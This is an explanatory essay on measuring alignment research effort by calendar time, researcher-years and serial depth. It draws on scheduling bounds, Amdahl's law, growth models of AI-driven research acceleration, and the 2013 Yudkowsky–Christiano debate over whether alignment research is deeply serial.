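# Calendar time, researcher-years and serial depth: three measures of alignment effort

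## What do calendar time, researcher-years and serial depth measure?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment research ranges from mathematical theories of goals and decisions to experiments on existing models. Many people in the field expect companies to build systems far more capable than people, and worry that an alignment failure at that point could be permanent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary business pressures don't force them to solve it first. These concerns raise the question of how much alignment work has to come before very capable AI, and whether researchers can finish it in time. The answer affects whether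 governments should slow AI development, how fast the field should hire, and how much of the research to hand over to AI.

Calendar time is the time that passes between two dates, however many people are working. A researcher-year is one researcher's work for one year, so ten people working for three years contribute thirty researcher-years. Serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the result of the one before. "Ten more years", "ten thousand more researcher-years" and "three more breakthroughs, one after another" could all describe the same remaining work, but converting one figure into another requires knowing how the parts of the work depend on each other.

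Serial depth is the least familiar of these measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named "total serial research depth" as the most likely reason that safe AI would not arrive in time in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). The philosopher Toby Ord used "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) for work that has to go through many stages in order, with each finished before the next begins. His example is a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one story before they can start the next. Ord thought that deep research might therefore have to start early, but he was less sure of this than of any other factor in his essay. The business examples that he knew of ran over a couple of years at most.

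### A project drawn as a graph

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea. *Parallel Algorithms*, by Blelloch and Maggs, defines an algorithm's work *W* as the total number of operations it performs and its depth *D* as the longest chain of dependencies between operations. The ratio *W/D* is the algorithm's parallelism, roughly the number of processors it can keep busy on average. The definitions are based on a graph in which each operation is a point, with an arrow to every operation that uses its result. The graph has no loops, since an operation cannot depend on its own output.

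A research project can be described the same way. For example, a project might have 17 tasks, three of which must be done in order and take 2, 3 and 2 years. The other 14 take a year each and can start at any time.

```
A (2 years) → B (3 years) → C (2 years)

T1   T2   T3   ...   T14      (1 year each, no arrows)
```

Assume that any researcher can do any task, and that a second person on a task does not speed it up. The total work is 21 researcher-years, with 7 on the chain and 14 off it. The serial depth is 3 steps. The chain time, the calendar time the whole chain takes, is 7 years.

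One person needs 21 years to finish the project. Three people need 7, because one can work through A, B and C while the other two do seven short tasks each. A fourth person doesn't make it finish any sooner. With 15 people, the short tasks are done after a year, and 14 people then have nothing to do for six years. With 300 people, the project still takes 7 years, and an employer who keeps them all on until the end pays for 2,100 researcher-years and uses 21. The 14 short tasks are parallelizable work, which people or machines can split and do at the same time. Extra staff help only while some of that work is still unassigned.

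Project managers call A–B–C the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, the scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. The critical path determines the earliest date on which a program can finish. Every other task has some "float", which is how long it can slip before the finishing date moves. Given enough staff, each short task in the example has six years of float. Task B has none, so delaying it by a month delays the whole project by a month.

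### Steps, and the years that steps take

In the simplest models of an algorithm, every operation takes one unit of time, so the number of steps equals the time they take. Research tasks vary in length, so "serial" can refer to two different quantities. Serial depth is the number of steps in the chain, which is 3 in the example. Chain time is the sum of the step times, which is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 years at today's speed. If every researcher worked twice as fast, chain time would fall to 3.5 years, but serial depth would still be 3 because B would still need the result of A.

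Step time also includes waiting, which faster researchers may be unable to shorten. GAO's *Resources, Effort, and Duration* gives the example of testing a satellite in a vacuum chamber, which takes the same number of days however many engineers watch. Suppose that two of task B's three years are spent waiting for an experiment like this. Researchers who think ten times as fast would then need 0.2 years for A, 2.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The total is 2.5 years, compared with 0.7 if the waiting also went ten times as fast.

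Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that experiments on AI systems "have serial depth". Trammell points out that some of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Faster chips shorten each experiment, reducing what this report calls step time, while additional chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without changing the step time.

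A different method can remove steps, which neither kind of speed-up does. Blelloch and Maggs open with the example of summing a list of numbers. Adding 16 numbers with a running total takes 15 additions, each of which needs the result of the one before it. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs' sums in pairs, and so on, also takes 15 additions, but in 4 rounds, so the work is the same and the depth drops from 15 to 4. Trammell's example is raising a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could get through those rounds in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

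Serial depth is a property of a particular solution to a problem, and the same problem may have shallower solutions. Nobody yet has a complete solution to alignment to draw a graph of. Someone who calls alignment deeply serial could mean that the approaches people have thought of are deep, or that every possible approach is, which is far harder to support.

The number of steps also depends on how finely the work is divided. A manager who logged each year on the chain as a separate step would report a depth of 7 for the same project, with the same chain time. In addition, the chain with the most steps may not take the longest. Suppose four of the one-year tasks turned out to depend on each other in sequence. The project would then contain a four-step chain lasting 4 years and the three-step chain lasting 7. Its serial depth, as defined above, would rise to 4, but A–B–C would still set the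 finishing date because it takes the most time.

### Three inferences that mix the measures

Adding staff may shorten a project less than proportionally, or not at all. In the example, going from one researcher to ten cuts the project from 21 years to 7, a third of the time rather than a tenth, and going from three to thirty cuts nothing. Fred Brooks made this the central point of his chapter on why software projects run late in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wrote that a project's cost varies with the number of people times the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task with no communication among them, as in picking cotton.

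Brooks also counted two kinds of extra work that the 17-task example leaves out: training newcomers, and communication between people whose work depends on each other's. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people and 435 for thirty. He worked through a case in which three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, and the first month's milestone takes two months to reach. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, so three person-months go to unplanned work. At the end of the third month, the project is as late as if the manager had hired no one.

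Brooks reasons from his experience as a practitioner and uses made-up numbers. His count of pairwise communication fits an operating system better than it fits 14 separate studies whose authors can read each other's papers, so his penalties are probably too large for the parallelizable part of alignment. His point about sequence still holds, because it applies even when communication takes no time.

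Many years of failure are weak evidence that a problem is hard if few people have worked on it. The example project takes 21 researcher-years, so one person would still be a year from finishing after twenty years. An onlooker might decide that the problem was close to impossible, though three people could have finished it in seven years. Christiano makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky. In Christiano's view, Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is very hard rests largely on his own experience of working on it, while society as a whole has spent very little effort. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) is therefore weak evidence that no such formula exists. Christiano thought that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", and did not conclude that it is easy.

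Rough figures for other efforts show how much the amount of labor per year can vary. The forum post *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) compares alignment with three of these efforts, including P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The last column below gives the post's labor figures divided by its years.

| Effort | Calendar years | Researcher-years (or equivalent) | Average number of people at work |
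|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 200 | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 69 | 3.3–3.7 million | 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP, unsolved when the post appeared | 55 | 3,000–6,000 | 55–110 |
| Alignment since 2001, unfinished | 25 | 3,600–27,000 | 140–1,080 |

Steam-engine safety took the most calendar time of the four efforts, but Apollo and the rocketry behind it took more than a hundred times as much labor. The labor figures are rough, because the post's author got them by asking AI models for estimates. The range for alignment spans the lowest to the highest answer, a factor of more than seven. Even so, no plausible correction would make the two measures agree.

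Christiano's argument that low total effort excuses slow progress is strongest for work that more people could have shared. It is weaker for tasks that must be done in order, because that work may only be able to use one person at a time. If a competent researcher had spent the whole twenty years on tasks A, B and C without finishing A, that would be real evidence that A takes much longer than two years. So it matters what the early researchers worked on, and a count of years or researcher-years doesn't include that.

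A million hours of AI labor is a total over many agents working at once, so it does not imply a century of progress. The century presumably comes from the fact that a million hours is about 114 years. Suppose 200 AI agents work at a human pace, day and night, for 5,000 hours each, or about seven months. Together they supply 500 researcher-years at 2,000 working hours to the year, nearly 24 times what the example project needs. By then all 14 short tasks are done. The agent on the chain has done two and a half years' worth of work, enough to finish A and get half a year into B, and the other 199 agents cannot help it go faster.

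The agents finish the chain sooner because they work day and night, so its seven years of work take about 19 months. The gain comes entirely from shorter step times and would be the same with three agents as with 200. It would shrink if B involved a long wait for an experiment.

Even for work that can be done in parallel, hours of AI labor can overstate progress. Two teams that do the same research produce little more than one team would, as Trammell notes, and copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. However, copies can also start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly, which removes much of the training effort that Brooks worried about. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once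 when machines take over from people. He calls the size of this jump, and how quickly the limit would rise afterward, an important empirical question that has "barely been studied".

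## How do the three measures limit one another?

In the 17-task project, the second and third researchers each brought the finish date forward, but a fourth made no difference. Scheduling theorists have worked out how the point at which extra people stop helping depends on the total work and the chain time, for any set of tasks with fixed dependencies.

Let *W* be the total work in researcher-years, *C* the chain time in years, *p* the number of researchers and *T* the time the project takes. If the researchers are equally able and nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start, then

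max(*W*/*p*, *C*) ≤ *T* ≤ *W*/*p* + *C*(1 − 1/*p*)

The lower bound combines two limits. A team of *p* people supplies *p* researcher-years each year, so it needs at least *W*/*p* years to do all the work. It also needs at least *C* years, because the chain takes that long however large the team is.

The upper bound comes from dividing the project into busy periods, when everyone is working, and slack periods, when at least one person has nothing to do. In a slack period, someone must already be working on every task that is ready, or the idle person would take it. That includes the next task on the longest remaining chain, so each month of slack shortens that chain by a month. The total slack, *S*, is therefore at most *C*. At least one person is working during slack periods, so at most *W* − *S* researcher-years remain for the busy periods, which *p* people finish in at most (*W* − *S*)/*p*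 years. Adding the slack gives *W*/*p* + *S*(1 − 1/*p*), which is largest when *S* equals *C*.

The mathematician Ronald Graham developed this kind of argument in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966), and Richard Brent gave a version for arithmetic on parallel computers in 1974. The table applies the bounds to the example project, where *W* is 21 and *C* is 7. The middle columns show how long the project takes if the team always gives the chain priority, and how long it takes if the team starts with the 14 short tasks instead.

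| Researchers | Lower bound (years) | Chain first | Short tasks first | Upper bound (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.9 |

Three researchers who begin with the short tasks are all busy for the first four years, but they don't start on A until the fifth and finish four years later than they could have. A young field that works through its quick, separable problems first could lose time in the same way. Graham showed that a team that never leaves a researcher idle while a task is ready takes less than twice as long as the best possible schedule. The best schedule takes at least *W*/*p* years and at least *C* years, and such a team takes less than the sum of the two.

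A team with fewer than *W*/*C* people, which is 3 in the example, is limited by labor, and a larger team is limited by calendar time. If the project had a deadline in five years, five people could supply 25 researcher-years by then, more than the 21 it needs, but they would still miss the deadline because the chain takes seven years. Hiring more people would not help, so they would have to shorten the steps or find a method with fewer of them.

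Serial depth sets a lower limit on calendar time. If each step in the chain takes at least some minimum time, the project takes at least that minimum multiplied by the number of steps in the chain.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made a related argument in 1967 about programs that are partly sequential. If processors can share a fraction *f* of the work and the rest has to run on one processor, then *p* processors speed up the program by a factor of

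1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*p*)

As *p* grows, *f*/*p* shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). In a 2019 Taylor & Francis textbook, Vivek Kale gives the example of a program that is 99% parallelizable and runs only about 50 times faster on 100 machines than on one.

In the example project, 14 of the 21 researcher-years lie off the chain, so *f* is two thirds and the speed-up cannot exceed 3, which is again *W*/*C*. Amdahl's formula underestimates the speed-up a small team can achieve, because it assumes that the other processors wait while the sequential part runs. For three researchers it gives a speed-up of 1.8, or 11.7 years, the same as the upper bound in the table. In the project, two people can do the short tasks while the third works along the chain, so three people can get the full factor of 3.

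People also apply the law to speeding up work rather than adding workers. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific work that AI can only partly accelerate. If 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, the whole gets done about 65% faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 67%. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it holds the proportions fixed.

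This use of the law has a further problem when several people work on a project, because the share of total work may be the wrong share to use. Suppose AI could instantly do all 14 short tasks, which make up two thirds of the work. A lone researcher would finish in 7 years instead of 21, as Amdahl's law predicts. A team of three would save no time, because they would already have finished in 7. Once a field has enough people, the time saved depends on how much of the longest chain AI can speed up, so automating a high share of the work may barely change the finishing date.

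### What research does to the assumptions

The bounds assume that someone could draw the graph at the start, but researchers often learn what the tasks are by trying and failing. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash program could build human-level AI, points out that ambitious programs inevitably meet roadblocks that were not apparent at the outset. Money then helps more if there are several possible ways around a roadblock, since separate teams can try them at once.

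This gives extra people a use that the example left out. Suppose there are four possible approaches to task B, exactly one of them works, and it takes three years to find out whether an approach works. One researcher trying them in random order needs 7.5 years on average. Four researchers trying one each need three years, but they use 12 researcher-years instead of an average of 7.5. The extra labor saves calendar time, even though only one person could usefully have worked on the task if everyone had known the right approach. The four researchers still can't finish in less than three years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* makes a similar point about sub-problems that are slow by nature, such as training a system in real time in the physical world.

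The bounds also leave out coordination. Training newcomers and keeping people informed, the overhead that Brooks described, can make a project finish later than the upper bound. The lower bound still holds, because coordination only adds work.

The bounds also assume that all workers are equally able. If only a few people can do task B, everyone else may be idle while B is ready to start, and the argument for the upper bound fails. An unusually good researcher can also do the steps on the chain faster than *C* allows for, which no number of average colleagues could do. The lower bound is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how quickly the best available person could do each step.

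### Progress as a power of the number of researchers

Economists who model innovation usually leave individual tasks out. Their standard equation comes from Charles Jones's work in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how people now apply it to AI. With *R* for the number of researchers and *A* for the level of technology, it is

rate of progress = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

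Here *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speedup is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". The exponent *β* (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

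For a team of constant size *R*, the time to get from one level of technology to another is proportional to 1/*R*^*λ*. This holds for any *β*, because *β* slows later progress by the same factor for large and small teams. Researcher-years are the team's size multiplied by that time, so they grow in proportion to *R*^(1 − *λ*). With *λ* = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers halves the time and doubles the researcher-years.

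The next table puts this beside the example project. The power-law columns assume that one researcher takes 21 years and that *λ* is 0.5.

| Researchers | Years, by scheduling | Years, by power law | Researcher-years used, by power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 7 | 10.5 | 42 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 63 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.1 | 210 |
| 44,100 | 7 | 0.1 | 4,410 |

For teams of up to nine researchers, the power law predicts a longer calendar time than the other model, because in the power law people start getting in one another's way as soon as there are two of them. For larger teams it predicts a shorter time, with no minimum, which implies that enough researchers could produce the result in an hour.

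Much of the difference comes from what each model describes. In a whole economy, a researcher who can't help with one invention can work on another, and total progress still rises. Researchers on a project with one required result can't switch in this way. If alignment needs a particular chain of results, its finishing time should be closer to the scheduling column once the field is large. The power law is a better guide if alignment can be solved by many different partial advances that add up.

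### What the estimates of λ can support

Published values of *λ* vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could compress technological progress, uses *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 for the whole economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. Those figures come from work by Ho and Whitfill, who compared the growth of three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in them.

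A *λ* of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if people helped one another so much that duplicated work didn't matter. Ord's account of the equation limits *λ* to 1 or less.

The likely explanation is that the data only weakly constrain *λ* by itself. If a field's researchers and its technology both grow at steady rates, the equation requires *λ* times the growth rate of researchers to equal *β* times the growth rate of technology. The two growth rates therefore determine only the ratio *λ*/*β*, so a *λ* of 0.75 with a *β* of 0.54 would fit about as well as a *λ* of 1.40 with a *β* of 1.01.

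Chan and colleagues ask whether AI that does AI research would keep accelerating. The ratio *λ*/*β* is enough to answer this, because in this model the AI keeps accelerating if the ratio is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three subfields the 90% range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

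To calculate how much faster a field progresses when it hires, we need the value of *λ* itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase would speed up progress by a factor of 32 if *λ* is 0.5, 178 if it is 0.75, and almost 16,000 if it is 1.40. At 1.40, a year's progress would take about half an hour. None of these values of *λ* comes from alignment research.

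*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises the possibility that *λ* is not constant. A fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving tasks on which extra researchers help less. The example project's *λ* falls in this way, from 1 for up to three researchers to 0 beyond that.

### Staff and schedule in software projects

Software engineers have studied the trade between staff and time more directly, because clients keep asking for earlier delivery. Barry Boehm fitted his Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, to 63 projects and published it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). For fairly small teams doing familiar work, the usual schedule is

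*T* = 2.5 × *E*^0.38

where *T* is in months and *E* is the effort in person-months. A job of 21 person-years, or 252 person-months, takes about 20 months with an average of 12 people. A job ten times as large takes only 2.4 times as long, because managers put about four times as many people on it.

This formula compares projects of different sizes, so it doesn't cover the effect of adding people to a given project. Boehm accounted for that with a penalty, under which finishing in 75% of the usual time takes 23% more effort. In the example, that means going from 12 people to 20 and from 20 months to 15, which corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.58. When Boehm and his colleagues refitted the model to 161 projects around 2000, the penalty rose to 43%, for a *λ* of about 0.45. Economists' illustrative value of 0.5 is roughly right for software, at least for modest changes in schedule.

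Boehm also thought that adding people and equipment could not cut a project's schedule below about 75% of its usual length. His data therefore fit a mixture of the two models, with diminishing returns at first and then a limit. Lawrence Putnam, who studied large software projects in the 1970s, found a much steeper trade-off. In his equation, effort rises with the inverse fourth power of the schedule, so cutting the schedule by a quarter requires more than three times the effort. The equivalent *λ* is 0.2.

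Boehm's floor is a rule of thumb based on projects that managers chose to attempt with the tools of their day, and few managers would have tried hiring a thousand programmers. The programmers also knew roughly what to build. Even so, the floor is some of the best available evidence that a fitted exponent stops applying when someone compresses the schedule far enough.

### A ceiling that technology can raise

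Trammell argues that growth economists have made the corresponding mistake about AI. Their models have diminishing returns to extra researchers, but each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds progress up by the same proportion, without end. Once AI does all the research, better AI means more researchers, and with Chan and colleagues' averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast within a year and a half, which is where their calculation stops. If the same pattern continued, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, the thirtieth would take little more than an hour, and infinitely many would fit into the first 19 months.

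Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. In his model, effective effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more computing power at a time. The simplest version of the model replaces *R*^*λ* in the growth equation with min(*R*, *P*)^*λ*, where *P* is the largest number of researchers that current methods can keep usefully busy. If *P* is 1,000, researchers beyond the first thousand add nothing until *P* rises.

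The ceiling has the same role as *W*/*C* in the scheduling bounds, except that it can move. A better simulator or a better way of sharing results changes which tasks have to wait for others. Trammell claims that today's tools limit how much effort people can use today, and that raising the ceiling is itself research, subject to the same constraint. He does not think progress necessarily has a hard physical limit.

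What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it never limits progress, and the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

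It is hard to tell from past data which of these to expect. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up, so that a lack of researchers limited progress more. If so, economists have estimated *λ* from periods when the ceiling was not limiting progress, and their estimates can badly overstate the effect of adding more researchers. In the example project, someone who timed the work with one researcher and then with three would see the time fall from 21 years to 7 and conclude that *λ* was 1. They would predict that 300 researchers could finish in under four weeks, but the project would still take seven years.

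Historical estimates could still rule out an explosion. If AI software has improved more slowly than the research effort behind it has grown, automating research with fixed computing power produces no explosion in either Trammell's model or the usual one. If it has improved faster, as the central estimates suggest, the usual model predicts an explosion, while Trammell's leaves the question open. He still expects that automating research will probably produce one, and his doubts are mostly about its timing.

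Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at time directly. He defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. If this has a fixed minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so progress can't become infinite by a given date, however large each improvement is. It could still be faster than exponential. In scheduling terms, each generation is a step on a chain, and the generation time is its step time. Extra researchers may make each step larger, but the steps still come one after another.

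### How far the objection reaches

Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson, one of the main researchers modeling an AI-driven explosion, accept much of this. They cite *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, where Trammell develops his model, as a reason to doubt that the usual equations hold for extremely large amounts of labor. Economists have tested those equations against growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues also agree that infinite labor could not produce infinite progress in finite time, since people must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a limited speed.

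They nevertheless think an explosion is possible, and Trammell's argument doesn't rule it out. A tenfold acceleration needs only eight or nine doublings, so a ceiling that starts to matter at the twentieth would not prevent it. The remaining disagreement is about where the ceiling is. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. The most important one they identify is training a new model, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, though nobody knows the limits of either approach.

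*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. But automation removes a bottleneck only if the bottleneck existed because machines could not do the task. It can speed up tasks that depend on one another, but they must still be done in order, so the paper addresses a different obstacle from Trammell's.

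Economists already have a formula with a ceiling, though it comes from a shortage of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard way of combining research labor with computing power, in which neither can fully replace the other. With equal weights on the two, the pace of progress is

(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *K* is computing power and *L* is labor, both set to 1 today, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one substitutes for the other. The post's example uses *ρ* = −0.2. As labor grows without limit, the second term disappears and the pace approaches 2⁵, or 32 times today's, in line with the post's figure of about 30. A millionfold increase in labor gets to about 24. The power law with *λ* = 0.5 would give 1,000.

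A company can raise this ceiling by buying more chips, but extra chips do much less for a chain of dependent experiments. The two ceilings could look identical in data on how progress responds to hiring, though they need different remedies. The post quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research, so the value of −0.2 is illustrative and the true ceiling could be far from 30.

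## Does alignment need a long chain of insights?

The example project has a three-step chain by assumption. Researchers have argued about the length of alignment's chain since June 2013, when Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would improve the odds of getting safe AI. He reasoned that extra researchers would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, because work on safe AI seemed "mathier and more insight-based", while teams could more easily cobble an unsafe AI together from many pieces.

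Yudkowsky had in mind a theory of how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its goals through every rewrite. He thought that ensuring this might require working out properties of the whole system that every part must support, which would be hard for teams that each see only one part. He ranked the depth of this theory ahead of the problem of giving an AI the right goals in the first place as a possible cause of failure. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the forum, had guessed the reverse order, because choosing goals seemed to him more philosophical and the world has much less untapped philosophical talent than technical talent. Such a shortage would slow the work even if none of it had to happen in sequence.

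The commenter knb explained why safety might need a theory when capability does not. To know that an AI will keep its makers' values, someone has to understand how the whole system works. A jumble of parts run with enough computing power might be very capable, but nobody could predict its behavior before turning it on.

Large neural networks have since turned out much like that tangle. Their developers made them capable by adding data, computing power and many separate improvements, without a full theory of how they work. So the 2013 picture of how people would build powerful AI has held up well. The picture of safe AI is harder to check, because it combines the claim that safety needs a theory with the claim that researchers can only build that theory one step at a time.

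### How depth could decide a race

Suppose the example project represents alignment, with 21 researcher-years of work and a seven-year chain, and three people work on it. Five people work on a rival project to build unsafe AI, which consists of 40 one-year tasks that they can do in any order.

| Change | Alignment finishes after | Unsafe AI finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 8 years |
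| Twice as many people on each project | 7 years | 4 years |
| The same people, all working twice as fast | 3.5 years | 4 years |

If both teams double in size, alignment finishes second instead of first, even though it got its full share of the new people. Alignment still finishes first if everyone works twice as fast instead, but its lead shrinks from a year to six months.

Christiano wrote in the same discussion that speeding everything up is neutral, so the effect depends on the difference between the things that speed up and the things that don't. The last row of the table roughly supports this. However, he was talking about economic activity in general, not parallelization. Growth that works by adding researchers looks more like the middle row, so his remark doesn't refute the depth argument.

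The result in the middle row depends on unsafe AI not needing a long chain of insights. If it also needed seven and a half years of sequential steps, doubling the teams would leave alignment ahead. Yudkowsky accepted that his claim was comparative. He reduced the dispute to whether safe or unsafe AI "parallelizes better", and thought the case for safe AI was weaker.

### Five claims and their odds

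Christiano's main objection was that the argument needs five claims to all be true. He did not see how anyone could defend giving any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance of all five below 1%. Five independent claims at 50% each would have about a 3% chance of all being true, so his figure implies an average of less than 40% per claim.

Yudkowsky answered that a long enough list of requirements makes anything look improbable. He could make a moon landing look impossible by listing many requirements, including some that turn out to be unnecessary, and leaving out the alternative routes. He called this the "unpacking fallacy" and said he first suspected it when he saw the need for a theory and the depth of that theory listed as separate items. He then gave his own odds, which the table converts to percentages.

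| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is safe matters more for the future than anything else | at most 50% | 83–91% |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is under way | at most 50% | not relevant |
| Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | at most 50% | 67–80%, together with the next claim |
| Compared with unsafe AI, the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | at most 50% | (see above) |
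| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | at most 50% | 91% or more |
| All of them | under 1% | about 50–70%, if multiplied |

The two estimates in the bottom row differ by a factor of at least fifty, mostly for reasons unrelated to depth. On the two claims about the theory, Christiano's limits multiply to 25%, compared with Yudkowsky's 67–80%, a difference of about a factor of three. The two men disagreed more about whether the future depends on a single event and about what a small change in growth would do.

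Yudkowsky also called the combined claim about theory and depth the main weak point of his argument, but he kept it because he found the opposite claim even weaker. He didn't specify how much time would be enough. Eighty more years would have been good news, but would not have convinced him. His odds are therefore only that safe AI is more serial than unsafe AI, and can't be converted into a number of steps.

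Christiano denied that he had committed a fallacy. He replied that a detailed story about the future usually is unlikely, just as any given lottery number is, even the one that wins. Yudkowsky's story has many varied alternatives. For example, there might be two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well, or many approaches that people need to think about in advance in order to tell them apart. The depth argument doesn't apply to most of these alternatives, and parallel work helps in some of them. He compared Yudkowsky's position to a claim that more engineers make a dam less safe because one of them might stumble on a way to build it before anyone understands it.

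The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because engineers who build a bad dam can usually learn from it and build another, while Yudkowsky expected the first very capable AI to permanently determine the outcome. If he was right, it would matter a great deal whether people understood such an AI before building it.

Chris Hallquist, another forum member, spent a few hours looking for experiments on the unpacking fallacy and found none that matched what Yudkowsky meant. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had found in 1994 that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, but those are alternatives, whereas Christiano had listed requirements. Nick Beckstead added that such experiments show that people answer inconsistently, but not which wording gets the better answer. Neither Yudkowsky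 nor Christiano offered data on how research problems depend on one another, so their odds are informed guesses.

### Hard insights and long chains

Yudkowsky moved quickly from "insight-heavy" to "serial", but these are different properties. Suppose alignment needs ten independent insights, each of which would take a brilliant person ten years. The serial depth is 1, and ten such people could finish in ten years. If alignment instead needed ten easier insights that took two years each and had to come in order, it would take twenty years with any number of people.

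The two properties do have something in common. An insight may require one person to hold the whole problem in mind, and a team cannot then divide the task. The step therefore takes a long time, though several people can still attempt it separately, as with the four approaches to task B in the last section.

Yudkowsky could have been right that alignment needed a long chain of insights and still have had plenty of use for recruits. The commenter jimrandomh was more convinced that semiconductor research was serially limited than that safe-AI research was. The semiconductor industry was saturated with money and had probably exhausted the gains from working in parallel, while safe AI had very little money. By the scheduling bounds, the chain limits a project only once it has about *W*/*C* people, and there is no reason to think that alignment had reached that point in 2013.

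Vaniver, another commenter, suspected that people may see their own work as more serial than it is, and other people's work as easier to divide. He suggested asking yourself whether you would prefer two copies of yourself for six months or one of you for a year. Both supply one researcher-year, so a strong preference for the single year means you think the work is serial. The next step is to consider the same choice for someone in another field, and what explains any difference between your answers. Researchers could do this for their own projects, which would at least replace one judgment about the whole field with many judgments about particular projects.

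Some obstacles to dividing the work were institutional. When a reader asked how to make work on safe AI parallelize better, Yudkowsky imagined a government with a proven record of good judgment running a secret project with thousands of researchers. He thought this might not reduce the serial depth required, but would let more people work at once without leaking results that others could use to build unsafe AI quickly. He regarded such a project as politically impossible. So part of the problem, as he saw it, was fear of publishing results, and secrecy rules could change that part even if no one found a solution with less serial depth.

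Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting as owencb, thought that science already has institutions, such as peer review, that make naturally serial work parallelizable, and that they let mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Once reviewers have checked a result, anyone can build on it without redoing it, so many people can attempt the next step at once. Peer review shortens the steps but doesn't reduce their number, because nobody can use a result before it exists. Cotton-Barratt concluded that extra work on safe AI would be only slightly less effective than it first appears.

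### Which parts of alignment are serial?

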